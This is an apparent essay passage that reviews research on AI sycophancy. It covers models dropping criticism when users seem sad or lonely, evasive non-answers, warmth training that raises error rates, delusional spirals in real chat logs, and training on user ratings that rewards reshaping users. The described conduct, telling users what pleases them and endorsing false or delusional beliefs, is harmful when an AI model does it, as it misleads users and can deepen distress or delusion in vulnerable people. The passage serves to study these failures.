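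This training also doesn't produce an estimate that anyone can inspect. The model learns what to say, and any estimate it forms stays in its activations. The training can't recover information missing from the messages either. Suppose half of the simulated users who send a certain message are angry and half are anxious, and the Oracle answers the two groups differently. The training then rewards the model for giving each kind of reply about half the time. A real user who sent that message would often get a reply meant for someone in a different mood, and nothing would show that the model had guessed.

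## How the estimate changes the answer

Misjudging a user's mood may do little harm if it affects only the tone of the reply. Suppose the woman asks whether she was unfair to her sister, and the model would say yes about a stranger who had acted the same way. If it marks her as distressed and still says yes, but gently and after some sympathy, only the tone has changed. If it tells her she did nothing wrong, or talks about how painful quarrels are without answering her question, the estimate has changed the substance of the reply.

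Only a change of verdict is *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them instead of the judgment the model gives when it isn't addressing them. Her distress is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it is rarely evidence about whether she was unfair. The gentle yes gives her the same information as a blunt one, and she may find it easier to accept. The distinction between changing the wording and changing the verdict is not always clear, though, because she may miss a criticism if it comes with enough sympathy.

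### The same post, with and without its author

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether models changed their verdicts. They took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others say who was in the wrong. They asked seven models to comment on each post as an account of an unnamed narrator's actions, putting the question to each model five times in slightly different words and using the majority verdict. They then sent each model the same post as an ordinary user's message, with no instructions, and collected one reply. Another model, GPT-4.1, labelled whether each response implied that the post's author had done anything wrong, and its labels agreed well with those of three people on a sample.

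Partial or conditional blame still counted as criticism, and so did advice to stop or correct the behaviour. Even so, when the models wrote to the author, the share of cases in which they dropped their criticism ranged from 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama-3.3-70B), with GPT-5 at 40.6%. The models seldom switched from clearing an author to criticising them, but they had cleared few authors to begin with. Llama had cleared only 25 of the 200, and its 4% rate of switching to criticism comes from a single post.

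These figures probably overstate sycophancy because only the third-party version includes a request to comment on or evaluate the narrator's actions. The other version just presents the post, and a listener who isn't asked for a verdict may reasonably not offer one. A fairer test would include the same request in both versions.

### The juror

One author had served on a jury and recognised the defendant as a man who had been a jerk at college. The juror had lost weight since then and kept quiet, and nobody noticed the connection. The juror pushed the other jurors during deliberations and was delighted that the man was now serving 18 years.

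When the researchers asked a model about the narrator, it called the juror's silence about the connection "a severe breach of their duty as a juror" and possibly illegal. When it replied to the juror directly, it started with how surprising and intense the experience must have been, then said that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial and that jurors have to be impartial. The direct reply is far milder, but the juror could still learn from it that keeping quiet was wrong, and it would probably still count as criticism under the labelling rules.

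The researchers then added a line of background saying that the user had been feeling sad lately. This time, the model wrote that the juror had managed to keep cool and that it was understandable to feel some satisfaction. The excerpt in the paper contains no criticism.

Being sad doesn't change whether a juror is allowed to hide a grudge. The criticism also mattered to someone outside the conversation, a man in prison whose trial the juror's admission might have reopened.

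### Adding a mood

Li and colleagues repeated this with seven moods and compared the replies with replies to the same posts without a mood. On average, the share of criticism the models dropped rose by 12.9 percentage points when the user was lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by 17.1 to 25.0 points depending on the mood, and Claude and Llama changed least. Neither version of the posts asked for a verdict, so the lack of that question can't explain these increases.

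The idea that models are sparing vulnerable people doesn't easily explain the result for joy. Joy had the smallest effect of the seven moods, but its effect was still more than half as large as that of loneliness. Any remark about feelings might steer the conversation towards feelings, or any remark about the user might make the model more accommodating. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the comparison replies had no background line. A neutral line, such as one saying that the user had been repainting the kitchen, would have helped. Until someone runs that test, only the gap of about five points between loneliness and joy can clearly be attributed to loneliness.

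How the model learns of the mood also matters. The researchers supplied it either as background, much as a memory feature might, or in an earlier message where the user said how they had been feeling. The overall pattern was similar, but Claude dropped significantly more criticism when users disclosed the mood themselves, with an increase of 16.0 points for distress. A company that tested only the memory feature could therefore conclude that users' moods affect a model less than they do.

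### Taking no position

The researchers also used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, where a response could agree, partly agree, disagree or take no position. When no mood was given for the user, some models agreed more with an opinion if it was presented as the user's own rather than a stranger's. Llama, for example, switched to full agreement on 39.5% of the opinions it had partly agreed with when they were presented as a stranger's.

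Sadness, anger, loneliness and distress mostly made models less likely to move to full agreement and more likely to take no position. When the user was angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no position rose by 63.2 percentage points, but GPT-4o had initially disagreed with only about 38 of the posts.

Li and colleagues call this *evasive sycophancy*. Some replies addressed only the least controversial part of a post. For example, when one user complained about political hypocrisy in online comments, models answered that online discussions can become heated. Others restated the user's opinion and called the issue complex, turned to the user's feelings, or asked an open question. Such replies are harder to recognise as sycophancy than praise is, because they can look balanced.

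### Is a softer reply always a fault?

Friends often wait a few days before criticizing someone who is upset. If the woman writes at midnight in tears, an assistant arguably treats her well by first making sure she is safe and leaving the question of blame until morning. On political opinions, taking no position may even be the better policy, but a model that does this should also take no position on a stranger's opinion.

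This defence works only if the criticism does come later. A friend remembers what she didn't say and will probably see the woman again. An assistant may never return to the subject, and the woman doesn't know that it would have judged a stranger differently. Li and colleagues collected only one reply to each post, so their results don't show whether the model postponed its verdict or suppressed it. A follow-up message asking "was I wrong?" would show which it did. If the model then gave the same verdict it gave on the stranger, its first reply was tactful.

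### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) did ask that question in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten everyday conflicts adapted from posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a version of "Was I wrong?", and a reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user was at all at fault.

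The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a memory profile that a model distilled from it. The table shows how often replies without context were sycophantic, and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
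| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Even without context, models often found no fault with users who asked directly. With a memory profile, Gemini would have gone from finding no fault in about 30% of cases to about 75%.

The rest of the study suggests that models don't flatter people more simply because they know them better. A memory profile contains less about a student than the conversations it summarises, yet for three models it had a much larger effect. The researchers supplied the profiles with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. Filling the context with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about any student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini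 and 15 for Llama. Llama's results are the least reliable, because long contexts often made it produce gibberish and the researchers had to exclude those cases. For the two models where they checked, how accurately the model had guessed a student's personality made no reliable difference to sycophancy.

Knowledge of the user did matter for political views. The models explained ten policy topics with and without the students' conversation history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. History alone made no reliable difference. The match was closer only when the model could infer the student's views from the conversations. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A model seems to need an estimate of someone's politics to mirror them,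 but it can tell people they did nothing wrong without knowing anything about them.

### Traits instead of moods

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, also tried to separate a reply's tone from its verdict. They gave nine models invented user profiles with random ages, jobs and personality traits, without telling them how to use the profiles. Another model compared each reply with one written without a profile and chose which was, for example, more validating. If the profiles made no difference, it should have picked the personalised reply half the time.

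On Reddit conflicts, the personalised reply was judged more validating 63.8% of the time and more hedged 68.3% of the time. It was judged to blame the user more 50.3% of the time, so the tone changed without any consistent change in the verdict. These percentages measure only how often one reply exceeded the other, so the differences in tone could be slight.

For requests for personal advice, the profiles seemed to make models more independent. Personalised replies were more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl attribute this to models using the user's traits to diagnose the problem differently. That may be useful, but it isn't necessarily independent judgment. If a profile describes a user as anxious, the model could attribute a problem her landlord caused to her anxiety, and this would also count as challenging her framing.

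In debates, the profiles made models more accommodating. The researchers had each model argue for an assigned position, and then a user strongly agreed or disagreed. Personalised replies were more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons, and the effect was stronger when the profile suggested that the user preferred validation. In a check with one model, neutral text unrelated to the user had no such effect. But in a ten-round debate, also with a single model, having a profile of the opponent did not make the model abandon its position more often, whereas arguments that drew on invented personal experience did. An argument from experience is also a new argument, so giving way to it isn't always sycophantic.

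Kelley and Riedl found no general shift in blame on Reddit conflicts, while Li and colleagues and Jain and colleagues found that models became more lenient. The difference could come from the information (traits rather than moods), the instruction to personalise, or how the researchers presented the conflicts. Kelley and Riedl reduced each post to a neutral summary and asked whether the user was justified, which may have kept the models focused on the verdict. If so, users could partly protect themselves by describing a quarrel neutrally and asking a direct question, though it is hard to describe your own quarrel neutrally.

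### When training for warmth changes the facts

Whether someone was unfair to her sister is partly a matter of opinion, so it is hard to prove that a lenient verdict is wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher avoided this problem in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) by using questions with correct answers. They rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then tested the models on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

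The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned being sad, but anger and happiness did not reliably change it. The gap was also larger, at 11 points, when users stated a wrong belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

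Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not become less capable in general. Asking a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

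So a company that trains a model to be warmer can't assume that only the tone will change. The study doesn't show that warmth always reduces accuracy, and the researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

### What agreement does to people

The best evidence on how such replies affect users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one that used probes to read models' assumptions. The researchers first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In an example that The Decoder reports, someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most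 popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Three randomised experiments then tested the effects of agreement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows the difference in average ratings on seven-point scales between people who received agreement and those who received criticism.

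| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear for real conflicts, where people had their own memories to weigh against the AI's opinion. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

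The reply's verdict affected people's judgment, but a warm, humanlike style made no reliable difference to how strongly they felt they were right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made no reliable difference either, although they trusted it less. This supports treating tone and verdict separately, even though training a model for one can change the other.

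People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI somewhat more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based on this stated willingness after one exchange, which is much weaker than relying on an assistant. The researchers also measured people's willingness to apologise, but did not check whether they later reconciled with anyone.

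A larger problem is that the experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral group. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from agreement making them surer. For the imagined conflicts, Reddit's verdict is some evidence that the criticism was right. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

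Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval, so the evasive replies that Li and colleagues found may affect a lonely or distressed user much as open agreement would. None of these experiments tested this directly. Li and colleagues varied the user's mood and measured what the model wrote, while Cheng and colleagues varied what the AI wrote and measured its effect on people, whatever their mood. The experiments therefore don't show whether distressed people are more easily swayed by agreement. They might even be less easily swayed if they already suspect that they were at fault.

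### Newer models

The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Li and colleagues ran theirs between January and May 2026, but none was newer than 2025, and one, GPT-4o, was from 2024. GPT 5.1, from November 2025, was the only model in Jain and colleagues' study that did not become more sycophantic when given a student's history or memory profile. That is hopeful, though it still found no fault in 41% of cases when given no context.

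Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives some evidence on later models. The company used a classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people sought guidance. According to a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, the classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic used the findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and both were significantly less sycophantic.

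When conversations are chosen because an earlier model failed in them, almost any later attempt will look better, for the same reason that heavy drinkers' scores tend to fall on a second questionnaire. A fair comparison would also give the older models a fresh attempt. But the newer models had to continue from sycophantic replies already in the conversation, which probably made the test harder.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult conversations about emotional reliance with users under 18. A model could improve on that test by encouraging a teenager to talk to her parents, and still be less willing to correct her when she is sad than when she isn't.

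## How the loop between user and assistant behaves over time

Most experiments on state-conditioned replies covered only a single reply. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister keeps talking to the assistant, the feedback loop continues, and over twenty exchanges a small effect can fade or grow large.

### An equation for the loop

The equation below is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any data. Let *s* be how far the woman's distress is above her usual level, so that 0 is normal for her and a negative number means she is calmer than usual. Four other numbers determine her distress after the next exchange:

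- *a* is persistence, the share of her distress that would remain if the assistant did not adapt to it.
- *g* is the effect of the state-conditioned reply for each unit of distress the system estimates. It is positive if the reply adds to her distress and negative if it relieves it.
- *e* is the error of the estimate, so the system reads her distress as *s* + *e*.
- *d* is a constant push from being asked or told how she feels.

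Together they give

next *s* = *a* × *s* + *g* × (*s* + *e*) + *d* = (*a* + *g*) × *s* + *g* × *e* + *d*

Her distress stops changing when the next *s* equals the current one, which happens at

settled *s* = (*g* × *e* + *d*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *g*)

It approaches this level only if *a* + *g* is between −1 and 1. The table uses *a* = 0.6, so 60% of any extra distress remains after each exchange.

| Situation | *g* | *e* | *d* | Distress settles at |
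|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, no adaptation | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Asking, replies add to distress | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Asking, replies relieve distress | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Wrong estimate, replies add to distress | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong estimate, replies relieve distress | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Asking, replies add strongly to distress | 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 | never settles |

In the second row, adaptation doubles the effect of asking, even though the estimate is perfectly accurate. The doubling takes time. If she starts at her usual level, her distress after one exchange is 0.1 with or without adaptation, because the first reply had no distress to respond to. After two exchanges it is 0.18 with adaptation and 0.16 without. An experiment that stopped after two exchanges would probably not detect the difference.

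In the fourth row, the system wrongly marks a calm woman as distressed, and she ends up with a real distress of 1, while the system's estimate is 2. If the company checked the estimate by asking her, she would truthfully say she was upset, and the company might conclude that the system had overestimated her distress but correctly detected it. When replies relieve distress, the same mistake leaves her a little calmer than usual. This could still harm her, because the assistant might have soothed her about something that ought to worry her.

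In the last row, *a* + *g* is 1.05, so each exchange raises her distress by 5%, on top of what the asking adds. At that rate, her distress doubles in about 14 exchanges even if the asking stops.

### Calming and amplifying loops

A loop is *amplifying* when *g* is positive and *calming* when *g* is negative. Even in a gentle tone, an assistant might amplify the woman's distress by getting her to go over the quarrel again or by agreeing that her sister has always been selfish. In the same tone, it might calm her by helping her plan a phone call or suggesting that she sleep on it.

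The sign of *g* also affects how long an ordinary upset lasts. Without any push or error, 8% of her original distress would remain after five exchanges with an assistant that didn't adapt. With *g* at 0.2, 33% would remain, and with *g* at −0.2, only 1%. (If the relief were strong enough to make *a* + *g* negative, her mood would overshoot and swing from one side of normal to the other.)

The same assistant can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. With *g* at 0.2, distress settles for someone whose persistence is 0.6. For someone who broods, with a persistence of 0.85, persistence and *g* again add up to 1.05, and distress keeps growing. A company that tested the assistant only on people with low persistence would not see this growth.

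### What the equation leaves out

Real distress can't grow forever, because the woman eventually goes to bed, gets bored or rings a friend. A more realistic equation would curve at high values, and a curved equation can have more than one resting point. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents such a model for beliefs. Once flattering feedback passes a critical strength, the user can settle into either of two stable interpretations of events, one of them delusional. In such a system, a small nudge at the wrong moment can have a lasting effect, whereas in the linear equation the effect of a single nudge fades whenever *a* + *g* is between −1 and 1.

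The equation also keeps the error fixed, though a user can reduce it by typing "I'm not anxious, I'm furious", and it leaves out any inertia in the assistant's state. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) built an AI agent with an explicit emotional state that changed with the conversation and shaped the next reply. The agent was tested in a scripted 25-turn conversation that turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. With moderate inertia, its state recovered in all five runs as soon as the conversation improved, but with high inertia it never recovered before the end. No people took part, but an assistant that updates its estimate of a user slowly might similarly keep consoling her long after she had cheered up.

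### A chatbot that mirrors people and still cheers them up

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) has the best turn-by-turn measurements of mood in such a loop. In the study, 334 people each had three conversations of about five minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4, on topics ranging from gratitude to hurt feelings. Another 193 people wrote for about a minute on each of twelve topics. People were happier after chatting than after writing on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was largest for the gloomiest ones.

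The researchers had GPT-4 rate the tone of every message from 0 to 10. A one-point difference in the chatbot's tone predicted a 0.35-point difference in the user's next message, and the user's tone predicted the chatbot's equally strongly. A one-point difference in the user's own previous tone predicted a difference of only 0.21 points. The chatbot's tone therefore followed the user's, including when the user became gloomier, but it was more positive than the user's in 90% of cases.

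Mirroring corresponds to a positive *g*, the amplifying kind. Roughly, *a* is 0.21 and *g* is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12. They add up to 0.33, so changes in tone should fade quickly. Allowing for the persistence of the chatbot's own tone raises the sum to around 0.5 at most. The improvement seems to come from the chatbot's steady cheerfulness, which acts like a negative *d*. So a chatbot can reflect a user's mood and still lift it, provided it stays somewhat more positive throughout.

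The comparison with writing is less convincing than the turn-by-turn data. People who wrote rated their happiness about a minute after recalling something painful, while those who chatted did so after about five minutes, so some of the difference in happiness could be due to the memory wearing off. Users' tone also drifted slightly downwards on happy topics, as one would expect if moods tend to return to normal whether they start high or low. The paper describes random assignment of topics but not of people to chatting or writing, and the groups differed in age and sex. However, their first messages were very similar, which suggests they began in much the same mood.

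Heffner and colleagues measured only how people felt immediately afterwards. A randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, tested for longer-lasting relief. Moore and colleagues cite the trial in their study of harmful conversations (discussed below). American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had fewer symptoms after using Therabot than people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that Therabot helped, but the people on the waiting list had no chatbot, so the benefit could have come from standard therapy exercises, regular attention or the expectation of getting better, rather than from replies that adapted to each patient's mood.

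### Learning to see sadness

People can also absorb an AI's errors about emotion. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people called 53% of all the sets sad. An image-recognition system trained on these answers then called 65% of new sets sad.

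A new group of 50 people judged sets of faces alone and then alongside this system, giving their own answer for each set before seeing the AI's. They still picked up the system's tendency to answer "sad." Their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time when they worked alone, 56.3% on average with the AI, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. There was no reliable shift when other people took the AI's place.

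Both the AI's answers and its label contributed. People shifted by roughly six percentage points with an AI presented as an AI, about four with an AI presented as a person, and about two and a half with a person presented as an AI.

The system exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a small tilt towards sadness, it reproduced the tilt without exaggerating it. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every set sad, since guessing "sad" was the only way to do better than chance. This is worrying for any system that learns to estimate mood from human judgments, because people often disagree about how someone else feels.

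In a separate task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgments about as much as a biased one skewed them, but people said the accurate one had influenced them more. A user who has picked up an assistant's gloomy reading of her life may therefore not realize that it came from the assistant.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment with faces tested only part of a loop. Nobody retrained the AI on the second group's more biased answers, and the AI did not adapt to the person it was paired with. The participants were also judging strangers' faces. They may have known much more about their own feelings, and so been harder to influence when judging those.

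### Spirals that need no faulty reasoning

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres started using a chatbot for office work. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. Researchers call this a *delusional spiral*, in which someone becomes extremely confident in an outlandish belief during long conversations with a chatbot.

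It is tempting to suppose that this happens only to people who reason badly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that idea with a simulated user who always revises her beliefs by the mathematically correct amount, given what she assumes about the chatbot. She starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. Each round has three steps:

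1. She states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what she has just said, and makes it up if necessary.
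3. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds the user gives to the side it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. One alarming report moves her from 50% to 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous. She is then more likely to voice the fear, and so more likely to hear support for it. Once she has received twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

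One study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals, in which the user became sure of something false, were very rare with an impartial chatbot and clearly more common when even 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users spiralled. The other half became just as sure of the truth, but only because they had happened to voice that opinion early on.

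The most useful comparison is with a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of what the user said. It also caused spirals, but fewer at every level. The two chatbots differed only in whether their replies depended on the user's opinion, so the loop must have caused the extra spirals.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, the chatbot could report only true evidence. In the other, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much. Each remedy made spirals rarer, but even together they did not eliminate them. A chatbot that never lies can still choose which truths to mention. Users who knew about sycophancy found it harder to detect when the chatbot selected truths than when it invented evidence, so they spiralled more often with the truthful chatbot.

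Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a spiral. But that limit depends on the simulation's assumptions that the user hears only from the chatbot and takes every reply seriously. A person who stubbornly ignores the chatbot, or asks a doctor, would be safer than the simulated user. The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require poor reasoning, but not how vulnerable actual people are.

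The researchers also suggest extending the model to *co-rumination*, in which teenage friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. Co-rumination can happen without a chatbot, and it resembles the case of the woman and her sister more closely than delusion does.

### A psychiatric account

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain why some people may be at greater risk. Two of them work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. In their account, the user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user then writes with more conviction, which shapes the next reply. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so each validating reply may move them further. Socially anxious people may prefer a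 companion who can't reject them, and lonely people may talk to it for longer. Both groups then have fewer chances to test an idea on someone who might disagree.

To illustrate the mechanism, researchers ran 300 ten-turn conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the chatbot and users with varying levels of paranoia. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence about people, because the same model played the user and the chatbot. They also instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of which encouraged paranoia.

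*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that passes from one person to another. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that applying the term to a chatbot and its user is more figurative than accurate, since a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This is a fair objection to the name, but a loop of validation could exist whether or not the chatbot believes anything.

### The transcripts of people who were harmed

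*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. Several of them came from a support group, and one had died by suicide. A language model labelled each message, and it found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots'. The definition of sycophancy included summarising what the user had said, which good listeners also do, so the 70% figure is less damning than it sounds. But 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, which is harder to defend.

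After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs to estimate who was influencing whom. Their model is a more elaborate relative of the loop equation. Each delusional message raises the chance of further ones, and its influence then decays. They estimated the decay separately for four routes:

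| Influence | Half gone after (turns) | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

The last column converts the paper's averages from a logarithmic scale. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit the logs much worse. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but it faded almost at once. The largest influence on average was the chatbot's consistency with what it had already written, which the loop equation leaves out.

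If that is right, starting a fresh conversation might interrupt a spiral more effectively than improving how well the chatbot reads the user. It wouldn't stop a determined user, though. One person in Moore and colleagues' sample had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, and pasted it into one new conversation after another.

Mehta and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's behaviour, because deliberately prolonging someone's delusion would be unethical. Their method shows that one side's messages help predict the other's, but this could also happen if both were following the same topic. The labelling may also exaggerate the links. The language model that labelled each message was given the three before it as well, so an obviously delusional message may have made the next one look delusional too.

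Cheng and colleagues, who studied what models assume about users, examined 8 of these transcripts, each more than 500 turns long, from 6 of the people. They had three models estimate what the user wanted at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for wanting support, company or validation rose as the conversation went on. Llama-70B's scores for these fell, as did its scores for wanting information or practical help, perhaps because it handles long texts badly.

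The rise fits the idea that the estimate grows with the loop, but it doesn't show that the estimate became less accurate. These users may really have wanted more support as they drew away from other people. Scores also rose in 180 simulated conversations, so the pattern may be common in long conversations, including harmless ones. The three transcript studies don't independently confirm one another, since they draw on much the same small group of people.

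### How often spirals happen

Transcripts from harmed users show that spirals occur, but not how often. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so every person in the sample necessarily showed some. These logs also can't show what distinguishes a spiral from an ordinary long conversation. If chatbots flatter contented heavy users just as much, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. Checking this would require equally long logs from people who were fine, which the study lacks.

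Selecting people from a support group probably also leaves out those who still believe their chatbot's revelations, because someone has to suspect that something went wrong before joining.

Broader samples suggest that severe cases are rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to assess 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. The tool assessed each conversation separately, so it could have missed beliefs that grew over weeks of short chats. It also measured only the potential for distortion, so most of these users may have come to no harm.

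For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre. They found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had got worse with chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases, and to have set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode. The true number of cases is probably higher, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes.

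Bergson and colleagues say that their figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's figure is about five times as high, and the two are hard to compare because OpenAI's counts anyone who shows signs, whether or not the chatbot made them worse. Even 0.07% of a billion weekly users would be 700,000 people, though some of them would have been ill without a chatbot. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the evidence, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

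Mild amplification could be far more common than delusions, but it would not appear in any of these counts. A woman who stays angry with her sister for a week instead of a day has no diagnosis and no reason to join a support group. She may be pleased with the assistant. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, and companies can use such ratings to train the next model.

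## When a system is trained on users' reactions

Training an assistant on a user's reactions can teach it to change her mood as well as adapt to it. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes replies, each reply gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward depends on the user's later mood, her ratings or whether she comes back, a model may score higher by making her easier to please than by serving her well. In the loop equation, such training helps to set *g*, the effect of the reply on her state, and that effect may not benefit her.

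### A two-reply example

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister keeps asking about her quarrels and rates every answer from 0 to 10. The assistant can either always be honest or always flatter her. She gives each honest answer a 6. She finds the first flattering answer a little cloying and gives it a 5, but it gives her a taste for flattery, and she gives every later one a 9. The table shows her total ratings, along with the totals for two other ways she might respond to flattery. The numbers are invented.

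| Replies | 1 turn | 2 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Flattering, and she acquires a taste for it (5, then 9s) | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| Flattering, and she doesn't change (always 5) | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Flattering, and she loses trust (7, then 4s) | 7 | 11 | 23 |

The *horizon* is the number of turns that count towards the reward. If a user comes to like flattery, training favours honesty when the horizon is one turn but flattery when it is longer. Flattery's advantage comes entirely from changing her, since honesty would earn more reward at every horizon if she stayed the same. If flattery instead makes her trust the system less, a longer horizon favours honesty, so a company can't make training safe just by choosing the right horizon.

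Some users also already like flattery and rate it higher, as people did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Training on such ratings can favour flattery without changing anyone, so a safeguard against changing users wouldn't prevent the flattery.

### Systems that plan ahead

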